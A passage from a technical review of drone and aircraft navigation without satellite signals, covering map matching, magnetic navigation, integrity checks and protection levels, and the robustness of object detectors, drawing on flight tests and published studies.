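| Filter's uncertainty afterwards | 1.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Test result for a correct, high-scoring fix that follows | 127 (rejected) | 2.7 (accepted) |

In the first case the filter assigns almost no uncertainty to a position estimate that is wrong by 20 metres, so it rejects the correct fix that would have repaired the error. The next search area is also centred on the wrong place. Scores that are too low cause a milder problem. The filter gives good fixes too little weight, so the estimate drifts more than necessary.

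Software can also withhold a doubtful fix altogether. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, propose a rule based on the cost of each mistake:

accept if P(fix is false) < C_missed / (C_false + C_missed)

C_false is the penalty for using a false fix and C_missed is the penalty for rejecting a good one. If the penalty for a false fix is 99 times as large, the software should accept only fixes with less than a 1% chance of being false. The rule is sound, but it requires a calibrated probability, which a matching score usually does not provide. In their own test on computer-generated maps, Trukhina and Vashkelis had to use the score gap between the best candidates as an uncalibrated substitute.

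### What the flight tests measured

Published position errors range from a few metres to tens of metres, measured under very different conditions. Besides the two systems that match satellite images, one in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) matches the arrangement of buildings. In a German competition, the system in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) matched the heights of trees and buildings.

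| System | Height above ground | Flights | Position error | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 60–150 m | 5, about 9 km in all | 2.94 m (root mean square) | Real time on a small onboard computer |
| Deng and Sentis | Varied | 20, 55 km in all | 5.88 m (mean) | Recorded video, simulated odometry |
| Terlizzi and Fathian | 97–116 m | 7, about 15 km in all | 4.3–40.7 m when it found the place | Recorded flights, desktop-class graphics card |
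| Werner and colleagues | Below 25 m | 6 in competition, up to 1.4 km each | 6–11 m (root mean square) | Live, guiding the drone |

Four of the five flights behind Sharma's 2.94-metre figure had errors between 1.8 and 2.7 metres. The fifth, flown at 150 metres, had an error of 6.04 metres, and 21.7% of its matches failed. The drone flew at only 2 to 4 m/s. A fixed-wing aircraft at 30 m/s would cross the search square in three seconds, so a few failed matches in a row would matter much more.

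**Building outlines.** Terlizzi and Fathian tackled the harder problem of locating a drone within a whole city when only its rough position is known. A neural network marks the buildings in each image, and the software stitches the results into a small map. It joins neighbouring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle, together with the three next to it, by 32 numbers. These numbers represent angles, size and building shapes, so colour and season don't directly affect the description. Each match with a public database of building outlines then counts as a vote for a location.

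In seven flights around Denver, the top candidate was within 100 metres of the true position every time when the search area was 113 or 254 square kilometres. At 452 square kilometres, it was that close in five of the seven flights, and in the other two none of the ten best candidates was. Two older methods found the right place in none of the seven flights at 254 square kilometres.

The method succeeded on all seven flights, which is encouraging, but seven flights are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate as high as about 35%. All the flights took place near midday and mostly in clear weather, with the camera pointing straight down. The method also takes time, because the drone has to see enough buildings. In the smallest of these three areas, the position estimate became stable after 49 selected images on average, which could take up to four minutes of flying.

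**AeroMap3D.** Deng and Sentis covered by far the most distance, but their drone recordings contained no raw inertial data, so they produced the odometry by adding random noise to each small movement in the satellite navigation track. The noise was large enough that this odometry, on its own, stayed within 50 metres of the true position only 14.9% of the time. But random errors with an average of zero partly cancel, whereas real odometry often has a steady error in scale or heading. Over 100 steps of 10 metres, independent errors of half a metre per step add up to about 5 metres, while a constant error of half a metre per step adds up to 50 metres.

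The simulated odometry also could not fail at the same moment as the map matching. On a real aircraft, the two may use the same camera, so bare sand or fog can make both fail at once. The simulated errors were also random noise averaging zero, which is exactly what this type of filter assumes. The result of 5.88 metres therefore shows that the map fixes were good, but it is weak evidence of how a complete system would perform without satellite navigation. Before any filtering, 95.7% of single images were located to within 50 metres, and the mean error among those was 14.1 metres. An operator supplied the starting position. The most accurate matcher needed more memory than the small onboard computer had, but a lighter one fitted and aligned 92.5% of the images.

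The most demanding test was a competition that SPRIN-D, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, ran at Erding airbase in Bavaria. Drones had to fly a 9-kilometre course through streets, forest and open fields without satellite navigation, staying below 25 metres. The teams received the waypoints on a paper map 30 minutes before the start and were not allowed to survey the area from the air.

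The winning team, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, used a hand-designed method similar to TERCOM. A laser scanner measured the heights of everything within a few dozen metres. The software kept only the places where height changed sharply, such as the edge of a building or a wood, then searched for the same pattern in public height data. In the competition, the threshold was a change of more than 5 metres. Because the method uses differences in height, a constant error in the drone's altitude cancels out.

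Werner and colleagues judged that learned map matching needed too much computation to run in real time on a small onboard computer, and theirs had no graphics processor. They did use a neural network to spot the flags at the waypoints, which took about a tenth of a second per image. Some rival teams tried matching against satellite images, but this proved highly unreliable so close to the ground. A drone at that height sees walls and trees from the side, while a satellite image shows them from above.

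| Competition flight | Length | Error, odometry alone | Error with map matching | Waypoints found | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m | 1 of 1 | Test finished |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m | 2 of 2 | Software fault |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m | 1 of 1 | Low battery |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m | 1 of 2 | Hardware fault |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m | 4 of 4 | Low battery |
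| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m | 2 of 3 | Low battery |

Map matching helped most where odometry had drifted badly. In the last two flights odometry alone did slightly better, but the difference means little because the team had to reconstruct the true path from the drone's own odometry, corrected at landmarks they could place to within about 5 metres. A separate test with satellite navigation as the reference is firmer evidence. The team gave the software a starting position 32 metres from the true one, and the error fell to about 4 metres once the drone had seen some trees.

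The longest flight covered about 15% of the course. Werner and colleagues say batteries ended the three flights of more than a kilometre, but their results list a low battery for only one of them. Speed was another limit. The longest flight averaged 1.4 m/s and ended after 16 minutes, and at that speed the full course would take about an hour and 47 minutes. Still, this was the best result of the competition. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and neither of the other two reached more than two waypoints. The biggest difficulty across the teams was getting reliable odometry.

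### When the ground no longer matches the map

Maps go out of date, and Dhaouadi and colleagues measured the effect by giving their system aerial photographs of Berlin from different years.

| Year of photograph | Building lean corrected | Median error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | 0.33 m | 0.67 m |
| 2023 | Yes | 0.44 m | 3.34 m |
| 2020 | Yes | 0.65 m | 0.93 m |
| 2016 | No | 26.28 m | 70.55 m |
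| 2013 | Yes | 2.28 m | 10.22 m |
| 2011 | No | 102.9 m | 110.4 m |

Building lean explains why the photograph from 2013 did better than the one from 2016. An aircraft photographs most buildings from slightly to the side, so their roofs appear displaced from their foundations. For a 50-metre building seen 20 degrees from the vertical, the shift is about 18 metres. Among the corrected photographs, the median error rises steadily with age. *OrthoTrack* describes the system as robust to maps spanning 14 years, but its median error stayed below a metre only with corrected photographs from 2020 or later. All the tests used the same height model, so a map with both an old photograph and an old height model could do worse.

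War damage can change a city far more in a week than ordinary building work does in a decade, and none of these teams tested over a damaged city. The geometry of the footprint method gives some idea of the effect. Each of its descriptors depends on six buildings, so if a share p of the buildings has gone at random, the share of descriptors that survive intact is

(1 − p)⁶

If 10% of buildings were destroyed, 53% of the descriptors would survive, but only 12% would survive if 30% were destroyed. Real damage is clustered, so some districts would remain usable while others became unrecognisable. Rubble could also add false building outlines. Fresh satellite images would help if someone loads them before take-off.

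Snow causes a similar problem. On one of the Denver flights, several days after a snowfall, the network mistook leftover patches of snow for buildings. The software had ranked the right place first, but lost it as the false buildings accumulated and recovered it later in the flight. The study included no flights over complete snow cover, which would be a harder test.

Repetitive ground can cause matching errors even when the map is perfect. Dhaouadi and colleagues saw matching fail over roads with repeated lane markings. Trukhina and Vashkelis score landmarks for how long they are likely to last and how rare they are. A straight road may last for decades but look like hundreds of others, whereas a bridge beside an unusual junction is both lasting and distinctive. In their simulated test, however, weighting landmarks by how long they last made no measurable difference. On Sharma's flight over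 farmland, 16.4% of matches failed, but the successful matches still reduced the error from 15.3 to 2.7 metres.

### Matching the Earth's magnetic field

Magnetic navigation does not depend on visibility, so it can work at night and above cloud. Rocks in the Earth's crust shift the strength of the magnetic field by about 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The software compares these small variations with a magnetic map. The main obstacle is the aircraft's own magnetism, which can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the signal.

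*Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports flights by the Australian company Q-CTRL in a Cessna in February 2025. With only an airspeed sensor to help, the magnetic system was 515 metres off after 365 kilometres, while a high-grade inertial system was off by 19.3 kilometres. The best result, 22 metres, came when the magnetic system also received its velocity in three dimensions. With that input the inertial system alone was off by only 319 metres, and the company does not count this set-up as complete denial of satellite navigation. At around 15,000 to 19,000 feet, the magnetic system's error was about 2 kilometres. Variations in the magnetic field fade with height, and public global maps resolve only about 3 kilometres. The system has not yet been tested over the sea, where the variations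 are often smaller.

Small drones can carry only weaker sensors. Lemonwala and Niure Kandel (2026), in *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, note that other teams have flown magnetic navigation on a military transport aircraft and on a drone. They simulated a weak sensor using data from real survey flights. Average errors were about 220 metres over ten-minute stretches, even though the map for one flight was 18 months old. Their method uses the predicted position to choose how long each measurement should last, because a longer measurement is more precise but its result can match several different field strengths. When the simulated aircraft began with its position uncertain by 1,500 metres, the median final error on one flight was 43 metres. But one or two runs in every thirty ended more than 500 metres from the true position.

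## Detecting a wrong position estimate

An aircraft cannot measure its own position error in flight or assume that the error is typical. In one of the magnetic navigation simulations, the median error was 43 metres, but a few runs ended more than 500 metres off. Knowing the median would not help the software recognise those runs.

Engineers treat accuracy and integrity as separate properties. Accuracy is the usual size of the error, and integrity is how far users can trust the position, including whether the system warns them in time when they should stop relying on it. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopaedia, explains that civil aviation usually states accuracy as a limit that 95% of errors stay within, while integrity requirements cover between 99.999% and 99.9999999% of errors. A system with a typical error of 3 metres would fail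 these integrity requirements if one position in 10,000 were a kilometre off without warning.

Research on camera-based navigation has mostly pursued accuracy. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025), for example, scores a drone system by its mean error and success rate. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (Zhu, Meurer and Günther, 2022) also distinguishes integrity from robustness, the ability to keep working in difficult conditions. Making a system more robust can reduce its integrity if the extra positions it reports in those conditions are unreliable. ORB-SLAM3, one of the systems from the long-flight comparison, can find its place on its map again after losing track, but it does not calculate the risk of choosing the wrong place.

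### Redundant measurements

Satellite navigation has a standard check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It runs inside the receiver because ground controllers can take hours to identify a faulty satellite and warn users.

A receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate its position. With only four, it can always find a position that fits their measurements, even if one satellite's clock is wrong. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) explains what each extra satellite adds. With five, a fault can make the measurements disagree, which lets the receiver raise an alarm. It cannot tell which satellite is at fault, because any four of the five still give a position that fits exactly. With six or more, it can leave out each satellite in turn and look for a set whose measurements agree.

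The mismatch is the residual r:

r = z − H·x̂

alarm if ‖r‖² > τ²

Here z is the list of n measurements, each divided by its expected error, and x̂ is the best-fitting estimate of the m unknowns. The matrix H describes how strongly each measurement depends on each unknown. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, ‖r‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold τ to give the false-alarm rate they accept. With two degrees of freedom, random errors push ‖r‖² above 23 once in 100,000 tests.

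Suppose three rangefinders, each accurate to about 1 metre, measure a distance of 100 metres and read 100.2, 99.8 and 112.0. The best estimate is their average, 104.0. The residuals are −3.8, −4.2 and 8.0, and their squares add up to 96, so the alarm goes off. But if all three read 12 metres too long, the average is 112, the residuals are close to zero and the alarm does not go off.

RAIM usually assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time. Navipedia gives a GPS failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per hour, while the risk allowed in some flight operations is only 1 in 10 million. RAIM can therefore miss no more than about one failure in a thousand.

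### Protection levels and alert limits

The software also computes a protection level, because passing the residual test does not show how large the position error could be. The protection level is a bound on that error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The software compares it with the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the software declares the system unavailable.

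The most dangerous outcome is hazardous misleading information, in which the error exceeds the alert limit while the residual stays below the threshold:

P(hazardous misleading information) = P(|x̂ − x| > alert limit and ‖r‖ < τ)

With an alert limit of 50 metres, the possible outcomes include:

| Protection level | True error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12 m | The position is safe to use |
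| 30 m | 40 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 30 m | 70 m | Hazardous misleading information |
| 80 m | 12 m | The system withholds a good position |

For one class of satellite-guided approach in civil aviation, Navipedia cites a requirement that fewer than 1 in 5 million approaches have a position error that exceeds the protection level without a timely warning.

### A network that finds runway corners

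Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University and A³ by Airbus, applied this method to cameras in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a neural network to find the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. Because the corners' true coordinates are known, software can calculate the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation) that best fits where they appear in the image.

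For each coordinate of each corner, the network produces an estimate and a standard deviation σ, which states how uncertain the estimate is. Training reduces the loss

L = ½·(e/σ)² + ln σ

where e is the actual error. A large σ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the average loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error on similar images. This encourages calibration, which for a position means that about 95% of the errors fall inside the stated 95% range. A network could also achieve this by giving the same large σ for every image, so the researchers checked that the stated uncertainties were usefully small as well. They were typically about one pixel.

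On 1,261 validation images, the average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the size and type of network. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. If σ is too small by a factor of 1.2, the ‖r‖² used in the residual test is 44% too large. With two degrees of freedom and a threshold of 23, false alarms would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

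The network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still give a small σ. The residual test provides separate evidence by checking the predicted corners against the known shape of the runway. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose could produce those corners from a runway of the known length and width, so the residual was large. The team then introduced the same 184-metre error into the rest of the validation set, and the test clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. They did not try any other size or type of fault.

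### Where a fault can show

Each corner gives two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image, so four corners give eight. A full pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves only two dimensions in which a fault can show.

A fault in the other six is invisible because it mimics a genuine change of pose. If the network makes the whole runway slightly too small in the image, the result looks the same as an aircraft further away. In general, a fault f escapes the test if some change of pose d would have shifted the corners in the same way:

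f = H·d

The estimate then moves by d, and the residual does not change. If a fault pointed in a random direction, on average three quarters of its squared size would go into the pose and a quarter into the residual.

Since d can be any size, the protection level is infinite unless engineers make assumptions about which faults can occur. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With four corners, its method can cover only one failure at a time, because each corner supplies two measurements and fixing the pose takes at least six.

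The 184-metre error affected both far corners at once. The error distorted the runway's shape, so the test detected it, but a protection level computed from four corners would not have covered it.

The bound for each direction is

PL = g·λ + k·σₚ

where g is the pose error per unit of residual for the worst fault on the list, and λ is the largest fault, measured by its effect on the residual, that the test could still miss with the permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, with σₚ as the uncertainty of the pose. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and give half of it to faults. Some corner is faulty in about 4 images out of 10,000, so the test may miss one fault in 80. Under these settings λ is about 7 and k about 4.6.

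They calculated the bounds for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with a random error of one pixel in each measurement.

| Distance to runway | Points used | Unknowns | Bound along the runway direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | 6 (full pose) | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | 3 (position only) | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | 6 (full pose) | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | 6 (full pose) | About 32 m |
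| 1 km | 30 | 6 (full pose) | Under 26 m |

Distance to the runway is hard to measure from straight ahead. At 2 kilometres, the near end of the runway is about 184 pixels wide in this camera, and misjudging that width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 11 metres. Moving forward also shifts the corners in nearly the same way as tilting the nose, so the software can confuse the two. If another sensor supplies the orientation, this confusion disappears, and the sideways and vertical bounds fall from between 24 and 52 metres to about 2.5 and 6 metres. Zhu and colleagues put the alert limit for an airliner's landing at around ten metres. These two bounds would be within that limit, but the bound along the runway would exceed it.

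These figures all depend on the assumed failure rate. With four corners that each fail with probability p, the chance that two or more fail together is about 6p². When p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is negligible. When p is about 1 in 775, it uses up the entire risk allowance, and no finite protection level is possible.

GPS engineers can take failure rates from historical monitoring of the satellites, but neural networks have no comparable record. Even if the corners were all independent of one another, a perfect result on all 1,261 validation images would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700, at 95% confidence. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a proven limit on this rate and a check of the network's calibration.

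### When every feature is wrong at once

A runway suits this method well because its corners have known coordinates, the software already has the right runway, and an error at one corner does not necessarily affect the others. An aircraft that matches the ground to a satellite image may have hundreds of features, which seems to provide far more redundancy. For example, 500 matched points give 1,000 measurements for six unknowns, leaving 994 dimensions in which a fault could show.

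If the software has matched the image to the wrong piece of map, all 994 may be useless. On a street of identical houses, a match that is one house off moves every feature by the same distance. This is a fault of the form H·d, so the residual stays small even though the position is wrong by one house. Adding more features only makes the wrong position look more precise. A spoofer that shifts all of a receiver's satellite measurements consistently defeats RAIM in the same way.

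This is a common-cause fault, in which one mistake corrupts many measurements. It also undermines the probability calculation. If four features each fail independently once in 10,000 images, all four fail together once in 10¹⁶. But if the software picks the wrong piece of map once in 10,000 images, all the features fail together at that same rate. That is already ten times the total risk that Bruvik and colleagues allow, so another check would have to catch at least nine in ten of these mistakes.

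Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets weaker as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated.

Correlated errors can also occur when the system is using the right part of the map. Zhu and colleagues show that motion blur can create a second set of corners, each displaced from the real one by a similar amount, and that overexposure can shift the edges of several objects together. Rejecting outliers may then make the position estimate worse, because if 60% of the measurements share the same error, a rule that discards the minority removes the good ones.

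Pairing image points with the wrong map points is another source of error. There are 24 ways to pair four image points with four map points, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair twenty with twenty. RAIM lists each satellite as a separate possible fault, but engineers cannot do the same for this many pairings.

### Checks for a wrong map

Recent work tries to detect such faults with evidence from outside a single set of matched points. *AMISS* (Shankar, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with faulty maps in magnetic navigation. A single magnetic reading cannot determine a position, so the software cannot compare several positions from the same moment. Instead, it calculates a position from all the readings in a 45-second window, then recalculates it with some of them left out. If the two positions differ by more than random errors would explain, it raises an alarm. To allow for a bad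 section of map, it leaves out every reading from a given moment to the end of the window.

The test used a simulated aircraft flying at 90 m/s and map errors about six times the ordinary noise. The table gives the results for flights that entered a bad section of the map at a random time.

| Target false-alarm probability | Missed faults | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.7% | 28.0% |
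| 1 in 10,000 | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.3% | 12.5% |

The missed faults were not dangerous by the standard that Shankar and colleagues chose. Position errors stayed within the calculated 95% bound, and the protection levels never exceeded the limit for some en-route flying, which is 8 nautical miles (about 15 kilometres). But the protection levels were still thousands of metres, far too large for a drone that has to follow a valley. The researchers also had to assume how often maps are faulty (1 in 10,000), and they did not address errors that affect neighbouring survey points, which they left for later work.

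Comparing positions over time detects a wrong map match when it is inconsistent with earlier positions, but may miss a constant shift. If streets repeat at equal intervals, each new image could be matched to a place one street too far east. The movement between these positions would still match the odometry.

Software can also check whether other places would fit equally well, which Sharma's confidence score did not measure. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) describes a check for aircraft on the ground that computes the mismatch between image and map at each possible offset. A painted number can produce one clear minimum, while a line marking produces a row of low values because the image fits anywhere along the line. An almost flat result indicates a bad match. Combining several images can resolve some ambiguous cases.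 However, if the true position lies outside the search area, the software may still find a clear minimum in the wrong place.

Trukhina and Vashkelis propose counting contradictions between the map and the camera image as well as agreement. If the map has a road where the camera clearly sees a field, that counts against the match. If something hides the spot, the software treats the spot as unknown. In their simulated test, handling unknown areas this way raised the share of correct first choices from 95.0% to 95.5%, too small a difference to be conclusive in 220 trials. The right place was always among the ten candidates, so the test did not cover cases where the true position was missing from the list.

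Another option is to train a classifier to detect wrong estimates. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024) notes that integrity monitoring has received little attention in visual navigation. The same team had earlier trained a classifier to predict whether each match was within a set tolerance, but tested it on recorded data, not on a moving robot. Distribution shift can affect such a classifier and the matcher it monitors at the same time.

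Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring every stage, from the brightness of the image to the final position. A blur detector could catch an error that does not show up in the residual. Sensors that do not share the camera's weaknesses would help more. A magnetic fix uses neither the camera nor the satellite image, so it is unlikely to repeat the camera's mistake. But in simulation, a small drone's magnetic sensor gave a position error of around 220 metres, so it could catch a match to the wrong town but not to the wrong street.

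### The cost in availability

Stricter checks reject more false position fixes, but also more good ones. Trukhina and Vashkelis measure this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of fixes that the software accepts and risk is the share of accepted fixes that are false. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 fixes are false. If rejecting the 300 least certain fixes removes 15 of the false ones, the risk falls from 2% to about 0.7%, but the aircraft also loses 285 good fixes.

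One response is to accept more risk. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge, 2011) argued that users outside aviation do not need aviation's conservative integrity rules, and that dropping them gives smaller bounds and better availability. The same might be true of a small drone over empty land. Raising the accepted risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 shrinks the bound on normally distributed errors by only about 38%. Leaving out faults rarer than the accepted risk shrinks the bound more, but those faults remain just as likely.

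An airliner that loses one source of position can usually switch to another, but an aircraft in a denied environment that rejects a map fix may have only odometry left. If the alert limit is 50 metres, the last fix was accurate to 10 metres and drift is 1% of the distance flown, the aircraft can fly 4 kilometres before the error reaches the limit. That takes just over two minutes at 30 m/s. At 10% drift, as on one of the long helicopter flights, it can fly only 400 metres, which takes about 13 seconds. A useful protection level therefore has to include a bound on drift, which average drift figures from test flights do not provide.

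## Recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions

An aircraft that can work out its position still has to identify what it is flying over. Without a data link, it relies on an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. Distribution shift, a mismatch between the training images and those seen in flight, is hard to avoid because military developers have few images to train on and an aircraft may have to fly in weather, seasons or terrain that those images don't cover.

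### From an image to labelled boxes

A detector's input is a grid of numbers. In a colour photograph they stand for reflected light, and in a thermal infrared image for the heat that objects give off. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) transmits microwaves and combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. The processing is much the same for all three:

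1. The network's early layers pick out edges and textures. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as wheels or a turret.
2. For many places in the image, the network predicts a box (a centre, a width and a height) and a score for each label.
3. The software discards boxes with scores below a threshold. If several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

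Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, write the loss that training reduces as

L = L_label + λ · L_box

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises badly placed boxes, and λ sets the balance between them.

Lowering the score threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. It usually also lowers precision, the share of detections that are right. Researchers count a detection as right if its box overlaps the true box enough, which they measure as "intersection over union":

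IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover

The usual minimum IoU is 0.5. Average precision at that minimum, or AP50, summarises precision across all score thresholds as a single number, where 100 is perfect. Detectors score poorly on small objects by this measure. A 4-pixel error in placing a box 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.92, but the same error on a 10-pixel box gives 0.43, which counts as a miss.

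### Accuracy on a small onboard computer

Larger networks usually recognise more but need more power. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) compares three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on drone images of Chinese streets. It reports their speeds on a compact computer of the kind that drones can carry.

| Network size | AP50 (mean over object types) | Images per second at 10 W | Images per second at 40 W |
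|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 37.6 | 43.7 | 93.5 |
| Small | 41.6 | 24.5 | 62.9 |
| Medium | 46.3 | 11.5 | 29.5 |

At 10 watts, the nano network detects objects nearly four times as fast as the medium one, but its accuracy is about 9 points lower.

Image size is another constraint. The networks in this comparison received images 640 pixels across. Shrinking a 4,000-pixel photograph to that width would leave a 50-pixel person only 8 pixels wide. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study of detectors for search and rescue, avoids this by cutting each large photograph into 20 overlapping tiles. But even if a tile took no longer than a 640-pixel image, the medium network at 10 watts would need about 1.7 seconds per photograph, during which an aircraft flying at 30 m/s would cover 52 metres.

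### Why developers use simulated images

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, give two main reasons for the shortage of training images. Armed forces restrict access to operational images, and photographing every vehicle in every setting, from every angle and distance, would cost too much. Public images only partly help. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the internet has fewer pictures of military vehicles than of dogs, and that the vehicles appear in less varied surroundings.

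Detectors trained on civilian images are one alternative. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of these detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, which partners in a European defence project had recorded in France and Norway. The footage has never been public, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The best reached an AP50 (average precision at a minimum overlap of 0.5 between predicted and actual boxes) of 29.3. On small objects filmed from the air, no detector scored above 10 on a stricter measure that averages over minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Larger networks did better, but they are harder to run on a small drone.

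Further training on civilian drone images raised one detector's AP50 on the aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered it on the ground-level footage from 26.9 to 18.9.

Some of the low scores overstate the problem. The correct boxes around tanks included the gun barrel, but a detector trained on cars sometimes boxed only the hull, so the scoring could count a tank it had found as missed. But the task was easier than a military one, because Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, trucks and family cars into a single "vehicle" label.

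Simulation can produce as many labelled images as a developer wants. Fokkinga and colleagues measured how far these images can replace real ones by training a detector to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle and testing it on 449 real photographs.

| Training images | AP50 with 8 real photographs per type | AP50 with 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
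| Real, simulated and AI-generated | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The detector scored 26.6 when trained on 2,250 simulated images and no real ones, compared with 62.9 when trained on 120 real photographs. Simulated images worked much better as a supplement to real ones. Training on eight real photographs of each type, combined with simulated and AI-generated images, worked about as well as training on 24 real photographs alone.

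These figures probably understate how much performance drops between simulation and the field. The test photographs came from the same web search as the real training photographs, and most show a vehicle from close up. A detector on a drone would have to find vehicles that look smaller, are seen from steeper angles and are often partly hidden by trees.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews possible causes of the gap. Simulated images have less fine texture than real ones, and a network can learn to rely on artefacts of the simulator. A few real photographs may correct such habits. One study it cites found that networks trained on real images differed from those trained on simulated images mainly in their later layers, so a little real data might be enough to change how a network combines the edges and textures it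 has already learned. Several studies also found that varying the lighting, backgrounds and poses helped more than making the images look realistic. Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that developers can close the gap completely, because nobody can simulate a variation they have not anticipated.

Radar developers depend on simulation even more. A vehicle's radar image changes so much with the viewing angle that training requires images from closely spaced angles all the way round the vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) says that simulators are the only viable source of that many images, but that networks trained on simulations that poorly match real measurements perform badly on real data.

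### Darkness, dust and blur

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how well detectors find people from the air in bad conditions. They trained three detectors of different designs on clear daylight images from two collections, then altered the test images to imitate nine conditions at three levels of severity. They kept the score threshold fixed, as it would be on a mission. The table shows the share of people that one detector, YOLOv11, found at the most severe level.

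| Condition | SARD (lower altitude) | HERIDAL (high altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| Sun glare on water | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Motion blur | 47.8% | 0.3% |
| Smoke | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| Dust | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Altitude may not explain the large differences for rain and blur, because the simulated streaks and blur grew with image size, while the people in both collections were mostly of similar size in pixels. In HERIDAL's larger images, the blur was therefore several times longer relative to a person.

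The other two detectors also found nobody in the most severe low-light test, which cut the light to about 1/22 of its original level, similar to a dim dusk. Some of the loss came from the detectors rather than the images, because when the light fell only to a third of its original level, one detector still found 45% of the people in HERIDAL while another found none.

YOLOv11 performed similarly on real images, finding 2 of the 759 people in 300 drone photographs taken at dusk or night. The photographs showed lit city streets instead of open country, so darkness was not the only change. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani added moderately darkened images to the training data, recall in severe simulated darkness rose from zero to 18.8%, but the detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

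Most of these failures give no warning. If the detector misses everyone in a dark image, its output is the same as for an empty field. Glare can instead cause false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for one detector on SARD.

Thermal cameras work in darkness because they need no visible light, but detectors that use infrared images can fail when the images are degraded. Medeiros and colleagues took a detector trained on colour photographs and trained it further on infrared surveillance images of pedestrians. Its AP50 was about 94 on ordinary test images, averaged 56 over 14 kinds of simulated image damage, and fell to zero when contrast was strongly reduced. Thermal images can lose contrast when people or vehicles are close to the temperature of the ground behind them.

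A simple change recovered much of the loss. Medeiros and colleagues averaged each weight in the infrared network with the same weight in the original colour network:

θ = ½ · θ_colour + ½ · θ_infrared

The average over the 14 kinds of damage rose to 75, and the result on ordinary images rose slightly. One explanation is that the additional training had overwritten general knowledge learned from the much larger set of colour photographs. The remedy did not work for reduced contrast, where AP50 was still only about 11.

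### Radar networks that recognised the grass

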